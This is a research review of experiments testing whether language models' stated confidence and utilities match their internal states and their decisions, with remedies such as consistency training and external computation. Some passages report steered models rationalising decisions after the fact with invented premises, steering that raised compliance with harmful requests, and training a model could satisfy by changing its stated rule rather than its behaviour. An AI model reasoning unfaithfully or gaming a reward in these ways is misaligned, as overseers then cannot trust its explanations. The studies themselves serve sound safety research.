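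This direction clearly controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The researchers built it from questions on which Gemma was close to abstaining and questions on which it was not, so it may partly be a direction for writing "5". They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always wrote the digit with the highest probability, so a shift in probability from "5" to the other digits is almost the same thing as the decision.

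The earlier phases avoid this problem because the researchers measured confidence before giving the model any way to abstain. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in this confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

### Whether written confidence reflects the same thing

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma, to state their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence based on probabilities. Each measure helped predict whether a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other.

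A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in its written confidence and 58% in the other measure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state. This somewhat supports the idea that the number and the decision come from a shared state, but a state made of thousands of activations can hold several separate quantities. The steering results concern abstention and the probabilities of the digits, so they don't show that the same steering would have changed Gemma's written confidence.

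A related experiment suggests that it might not have. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, also steered Gemma 3 27B, using directions based on high and low written confidence. Steering just before the answer had no effect on Gemma's written confidence. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed it, even though Gemma did not have to give a rating until later. The two experiments used different questions and directions, so their results don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that the decision to abstain and the written confidence depend on activity at different points.

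The researchers also copied the activations at this line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. Gemma's written confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the text were the same. When they stopped the rating position from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating hardly changed. The rating therefore seems to come from an assessment that Gemma formed just after the answer, rather than one it makes when it writes the number. That assessment forms too late to have caused the answer, but it could still affect a later decision.

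A stated number can also change while the model's ability stays the same. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered three small models that were asked how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without solving it. On competition mathematics, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence went from 23.1% to 99.0%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction that best predicted stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the one that best predicted accuracy.

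### A direction for preferred tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for an internal quantity closer to utility. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks to carry out, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They then gave the models one task at a time and trained a probe to predict each task's fitted utility from the activations at the end of the prompt. Because each prompt contained only one task, the probe couldn't simply detect which of two tasks the model was about to pick.

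The probe's predictions on new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the researchers tested the probe on a topic they had left out of its training.

A probe could predict a model's choices by recognizing the kinds of task that the model usually likes. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the preference and kept the task the same. They added prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", and changes in the probe's score for tasks about cheese closely followed changes in the models' choices (correlation of about 0.95). Both prompts mention cheese, so the probe wasn't just detecting the topic.

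Researchers tested whether the direction affects choices by adding it to the activations at the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect. Gemma wrote no ratings in this experiment, so its choice can reverse without any written number.

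Steering could even make Gemma choose a harmful task over a harmless one. When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its value could stop Gemma from choosing it, but raising its value made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because most ordinary tasks already had a high value. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might work partly by making a task more prominent to the model rather than making it seem better.

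### Readable but perhaps unused

The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than it predicted Gemma's. This may be because Qwen passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, which could make it harder to steer at a single layer. Or the direction may accompany Qwen's preferences without controlling its choices. The direction isn't unique even in Gemma, where Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences.

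Other experiments also show a difference between reading information from a model's activations and controlling the model by changing them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read confidence from positions where steering had no effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the directions that work best for reading truthfulness and sentiment differ from those that work best for steering them. In the grid experiment of Okcu and colleagues, changing activations affected the model's moves much less than changing its written reasoning did.

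Even successful steering can be hard to interpret, because one direction can change several things at once. Steering Gemma along the preference direction throughout its replies raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Its rating of its own willingness to do a task, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 0 to 12. The rating and the choices therefore respond to the same direction, as they would if an internal valuation produced both. But the steering pushed the rating past both ends of its scale, so this is a crude test of what the rating normally measures.

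The direction may represent something broader than value. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a direction in Qwen2.5 14B that distinguishes opinions the model supports from those it opposes. Steering along it also changed whether the model called a headline positive and whether it accepted a factual claim. The model's written reasoning changed to match. For example, the steered model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order by writing that *i* comes before *h*. If steering raises both a flight's rating and its chance of being recommended, the model may have become more likely to approve of whatever it is judging. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same steering changes its answers to unrelated factual questions.

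### When asking changes the state

A rating can respond to steering and still be a poor measure of the state the model was in before the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate, from 0 to 9 at each turn of a conversation, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They used probes to track the corresponding directions in the models' internal activity before and after the question. The models rated a supposed state of their own rather than outcomes, but the procedure resembles asking for a utility.

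Steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. But even in the combinations with a clear positive relationship, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating on average, compared with 13.6% for the reading after the question. Asking the question shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the previous reply.

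The ratings weren't specific to their own concepts either. The rating was most closely related to the probe for its own concept in only nine of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give eight on average. A stricter comparison found slightly more specificity than chance. If utility ratings work similarly, asking a model to rate two flights could change the activity that the ratings depend on. The ratings would then describe a different state from the one that leads to a recommendation when the model isn't asked for ratings.

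### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Some steering experiments support the idea that models write text to fit a choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a software tool, such as a search function. A probe predicted the decision with high accuracy before the model had written any reasoning. At the highest strength, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, while steering along a direction from an unrelated task reversed none.

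When steering changed a model's decision, its reasoning often justified the new one. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally replied that it couldn't. After steering, it still recognized that the user wanted the song played, but treated the volume control as the way to play it and set the volume to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results when models answered questions. The steered models sometimes invented false premises to support the new answer.

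A decision can be predictable before the model has made it. If one flight is plainly better, anyone can predict the recommendation, even if the model reaches it by comparing ratings. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering while the model reasoned, so the steering may have affected the reasoning as well as any earlier decision. Steering only before the reasoning starts would be a better test. For utilities, researchers would then let the model write its ratings without further steering and check whether they change to match the new choice.

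### Which models researchers can steer

Outside researchers can steer only *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that define the network. Most experiments above used models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results may not carry over to those models, since steering failed on the larger Qwen model.

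In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used stories about characters feeling various emotions to find a direction for each emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and summarized its choices as Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to the model's activations for an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" direction added and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

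Across 35 emotions, the directions that were naturally more active when preference was higher also tended to raise preference when added (a correlation of 0.85). *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple averages of word meanings can reproduce much of the evidence that such emotions are readable from a model, but this objection doesn't apply to the effects of adding the directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that internal activity can change a large commercial model's preferences. However, Claude only had to say which activity it would prefer, not carry it out or give it a numerical utility.

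## Training and procedures that make the numbers more dependable

Further training changes the model itself, unlike steering, which affects it only while someone is adding a direction to its activity. Researchers have used further training mainly to reduce decisions that contradict the probability in the same reply and probabilities that contradict one another. People who can't retrain a model can still reduce some errors by changing how they ask for the numbers and use them.

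### Training a model to act on its own probability

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tried to correct the six small models whose decisions often contradicted their stated probabilities. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and described each case in prose. They asked each model for the probability of the event five times, without mentioning any decision, and treated the average as the model's belief.

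They then added a decision to each case, with five different pairs of costs, and described each pair in eight ways that call for the same action at the same probability. For the student who may drop out, a model might have to decide whether to pay 100 for support that averts a loss of 1,100, whether to stake 100 on a bet that wins 1,000 if the student leaves, or whether to choose a certain fee of 100 over a payment of 1,100 due only if the student leaves. Each version has the same cutoff as the earlier dropout example, about 0.091.

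The training examples paired the model's own averaged probability with the action that has the lowest expected cost at that probability. In one version, models learned to give only the probability and the action, and in another they learned to write out the calculation first. The examples did not use real outcomes, so a model that put a student's risk of dropping out at 0.05 was trained to withhold support even if that student did drop out.

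To test whether the models had learned the rule or just the wordings, the researchers held five datasets out of the training, along with two of the eight descriptions at a time. Short-answer training reduced contradictions for every model, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unseen datasets was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The improvement carried over less well to new kinds of payoff. When the training left out a whole kind, such as both descriptions that involve a bet, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability, depending on the model.

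Models that wrote out the calculation did better. The three most capable ones misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. Much of this accuracy came from the reasoning rather than the training, since the same three models erred in only 5% to 8% of cases when they reasoned without training. On kinds of payoff missing from the training, three models did worse after training than when they had reasoned without it.

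The models' probabilities also changed when the prompt included costs, although costs are not evidence about whether a student will leave. Before training, the shift was between 0.10 and 0.27 after allowing for random variation. Short-answer training cut it to between 0.02 and 0.12. New subjects made this shift two to three times as large, a bigger effect than new descriptions had.

The prompts always supplied the costs, so the experiment is good evidence that small models can learn to apply utilities they are given, but it gives no reason to trust utilities they generate themselves. The training also doesn't make the probabilities more accurate, because its target was the model's existing probability estimates.

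### Noticing that a cost is missing

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models detect when a cost needed for the decision is missing. In half the cases, they replaced the sentence about one or both costs with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to report a probability, identify any missing costs, and make a decision only if both were given.

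Untrained models that answered without reasoning identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing. Reasoning or a worked example helped, but no untrained model got above 87%. After short-answer training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others at least 93%.

However, training a model to both check for missing costs and make decisions made its decisions worse. When both costs were present, these models still misapplied them in 12% to 27% of cases. The researchers therefore had one trained model check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another that only made decisions. For five of the six models, this got the whole task right in 88% to 99% of cases, better than any single model did.

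This skill would be valuable, because a model that fills in a missing utility without saying so bases its recommendation on a value that nobody chose. But real decisions rarely come with two labelled slots for costs. A farmer who asks about apples and grapefruit may not mention that one bad harvest would mean losing the farm, and a model would have to identify that possibility before it could ask about it.

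### Penalties from representation theorems

Instead of showing a model correct examples, developers can penalize contradictions during training. *Position* (2026) makes the general case for this and gives a simple form:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × inconsistency,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The difficulty is deciding what to count as inconsistency. A list of separate checks, on negations for example, can miss a contradiction that involves three or more answers.

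*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes taking the penalties from *representation theorems*. Such a theorem gives the exact conditions under which some probabilities, some utility function, or both together could account for a set of answers. A penalty that covers all the conditions is zero only if the whole set of answers is consistent.

For probabilities, Andrews uses de Finetti's theorem, and the penalty is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. For the earlier probabilities of 0.62 that a bill will pass and 0.50 that it will fail, the trader could guarantee 12 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so the penalty is 0.06.

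For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about purchases at different prices. Suppose a model doing a household's shopping spends $100 on basket X when basket Y costs $90. After prices change, it spends $100 on Y when X costs $95. Each time it passed up a cheaper basket, so it seems to prefer X to Y and also Y to X. The penalty is 0.05, because if we ignored savings of 5% or less, the second purchase would no longer count as evidence of a preference and the conflict would disappear.

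Andrews' third penalty covers probabilities and utilities together. The model divides money among investments that pay out in different circumstances, and the penalty is zero only if one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could explain every division. This penalty comes closest to what an expected-utility calculation needs, but Andrews knows of no such test on a language model.

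*Revealed Rationality* proposes a training penalty but reports no training experiment, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would improve. Penalizing inconsistency in simple purchases might have little to correct, because an earlier test that Andrews cites gave GPT-3.5 an average consistency above 0.997 out of 1, though with only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Describing each problem in several wordings and penalizing contradictions between them is more promising, because it would directly target the effect of question format. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every condition and still have terrible utilities.

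### Training against sure-loss bets

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained models with a penalty of this kind. Part of the argument for the penalty is that ordinary training rewards one kind of inconsistency. Suppose people who believe a statement tend to write in one style and people who deny it in another. A model that predicts text perfectly will then give the statement different probabilities in the two styles, and more data won't remove the difference.

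The main experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. It judged simple statements, such as ones about capital cities or the lengths of rivers, both as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. The penalty was the profit a trader could guarantee when the probabilities of a statement and its negation did not add up to 1, or when the two formats gave different probabilities. All the trained models also learned from statements known to be true or false, and a control group had only this training.

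At first, the penalty cut the typical profit from negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control group, but accuracy on new facts was also lower, at 78.9% compared with 86.2%. Half of the runs had collapsed. A model can avoid the penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving confident answers that agree with one another but not with the facts.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score for statements known to be true or false, to penalize evasive or wrongly confident answers as well. The table gives averages over ten runs for each kind of training.

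| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit from the two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Accuracy did not fall, but its gain of 1.6 percentage points over the control group is smaller than the typical variation between runs. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the fact training. With the Brier score but no penalty, the profit from the two formats stayed at 0.137, so the better agreement between formats came from the penalty.

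The method was less stable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs ended with near-chance accuracy on facts (51.3%). Four more runs with different settings avoided this. A version of the experiment with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 produced similar gains in coherence, and its accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the control group. None of these experiments involved utilities.

Correcting the answers afterwards, without training, had mixed results. Dragonevskiy adjusted the untrained model's probabilities just enough to make them coherent. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for statements paired with their negations, but fell by about three points for statements asked in two formats. For example, if a true statement gets 0.9 in one format and 0.05 in the other, averaging gives 0.475 for both. This reduces the total squared error from 0.91 to 0.55, but both answers are now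 below 0.5 and therefore wrong, whereas one was right before.

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared 15 models' probabilities for stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, but Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Stronger models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that training for coherence would improve forecasts.

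Training for consistency can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested it on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and the rate of misaligned behaviour changed in every type of model. It also matters whether training changes what a model says or what it does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that rewards a model when its stated rule predicts its behaviour, and the model can earn that reward by changing either one. If a model claims that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm but decides as if it were three times as bad, such training could change the claim and leave the decisions as they were.

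### What averaging removes

The easiest remedy that doesn't require retraining is to ask the model several times and average its scores. Suppose option A deserves a score 8 points higher than option B, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. If the model scores each option once, it ranks them in the wrong order when this error exceeds 8 points in B's favour, which happens with probability Φ(−8/7.1), or about 13%.

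Averaging *n* runs divides the standard deviation by √*n*. With 15 runs, the standard deviation falls to about 1.8, and the chance that the averages come out in the wrong order is less than one in 100,000.

Now suppose that the question format also adds 10 points to B's score every time, perhaps because its description mentions something the format makes prominent. On average, B now leads by 2 points. If *b* is this bias, the chance of the wrong order is

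Φ( (*b* − 8) / (7.1 / √*n*) ).

| Runs averaged | Wrong order, no bias | Wrong order, 10-point bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 74% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 86% |

When a bias from the question's format is large enough to reverse the order of two options, averaging repeated estimates makes the error more likely, because it removes the random variation that sometimes put the better option ahead. A bias that added 10 points to both options would not change their order, so the ranking is affected only when the format shifts the two estimates by different amounts.

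A second format can help if it doesn't share the bias. Suppose we split the same 15 runs between the biased format and an unbiased one and give each format's average equal weight. A now leads by 3 points on average, and the chance of ranking B above A drops to about 5%. If both formats favour B by 10 points, splitting the runs doesn't help.

Random variation in a model's estimates may be small, which would limit how much averaging can help. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS 120B each question five times, it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging improved coherence only modestly.

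### Asking for the numbers

Before relying on a model's valuations, a user can test it on questions where it is obvious which way the answers should move. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts one such test from surveys of what people would pay for public goods. Models voted on an annual tax to benefit a watershed, the land that drains into a river. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year for five years on a household income of $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at that price, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o also valued a whole region less than the local watershed inside it. Such tests take little effort and can rule a model out, but a model that passes may still get the amounts wrong.

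Asking in more than one format is most useful when the formats differ in kind, such as a rating and a direct choice between two options. This takes more model calls, and someone has to decide what to do when the answers disagree. Using several formats matters less for the strongest models' probabilities. Smolin and Wilder could predict those models' decisions very accurately in a framing they had left out of the fitting, but their predictions for weaker models were much worse. For utilities, using several formats is important even with strong models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both failed the price audit of flights, apartments and hotels.

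Asking for related probabilities in one prompt can make them more consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS 120B about 14 overlapping events together, the contradictions almost vanished, though the answers could still all be wrong. Leaving stray remarks out of the prompt also helps. Mentioning that a phone battery was at 70% made the probabilities less coherent, and mentioning a user's gut feeling of 70% had one of the largest effects.

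Ratings that a program will compare need a single scale, with the same range and the same meaning for zero. The simplest way to achieve this is to have the model rate all the options in one prompt. If the list is long, the user can split it across several prompts and include the same two reference outcomes, with fixed scores, in each. Either way, a rating may depend on the other options or the reference outcomes, and any bias in the scale will affect every number. The user should therefore collect answers in a second format as a check and keep them separate from the ratings.

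### Computing the choice outside the model

Once a model has given its estimates, a short program can do the arithmetic, as in DeLLMa. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to emergency triage, using a model's probabilities to work out the trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals so that a hospital could choose its own balance. A program applies the same costs every time, while models apply stated costs unevenly. When the prompts in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* specified costs, even the single set of costs that best fitted each model's decisions accounted for only 74% to 77% of those decisions.

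Having a program outside the model compute the choice guarantees that the model's numbers determine it, but any errors in those numbers, such as a 10-point bias in a rating, carry into the result. The program also loses any information that the model has but its number leaves out. In the medical tests, a model's decision sometimes reflected information about the patient that its stated probability did not. A user can recover some of this information by also asking the model for its own choice and looking more closely at cases where it differs from the program's.

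The program should also report how large an error would change the choice. In the earlier example, a gamble between outcomes worth 90 and 10 beat a sure option worth 60 when the probability of the better outcome was 0.7, but only tied with it at 0.625. Overestimating the probability by 0.075 would therefore erase the gamble's lead. So would an error of 3 points in each utility, if the sure option is really worth 63 and the gamble's outcomes are worth 87 and 7.

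These margins are of little use until the user compares them with the model's errors. If changing the format typically moves a rating by 10 points, a 3-point margin is too small to settle the choice, and the program should return both options. The arithmetic is simple, but measuring the typical error requires an audit on similar items, and returning both options will often disappoint a user who wanted one answer.

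Close cases are best put to the people concerned. Ford and colleagues note that asking them the model's questions would also show which format comes closer to their own values. Collecting their answers takes time, though how much depends on the decision. A traveller can choose between two similar flights in a few seconds, but a health agency that wants to know how the public weighs income against years of life needs a survey, and the one about life stories involved nearly 3,000 people.
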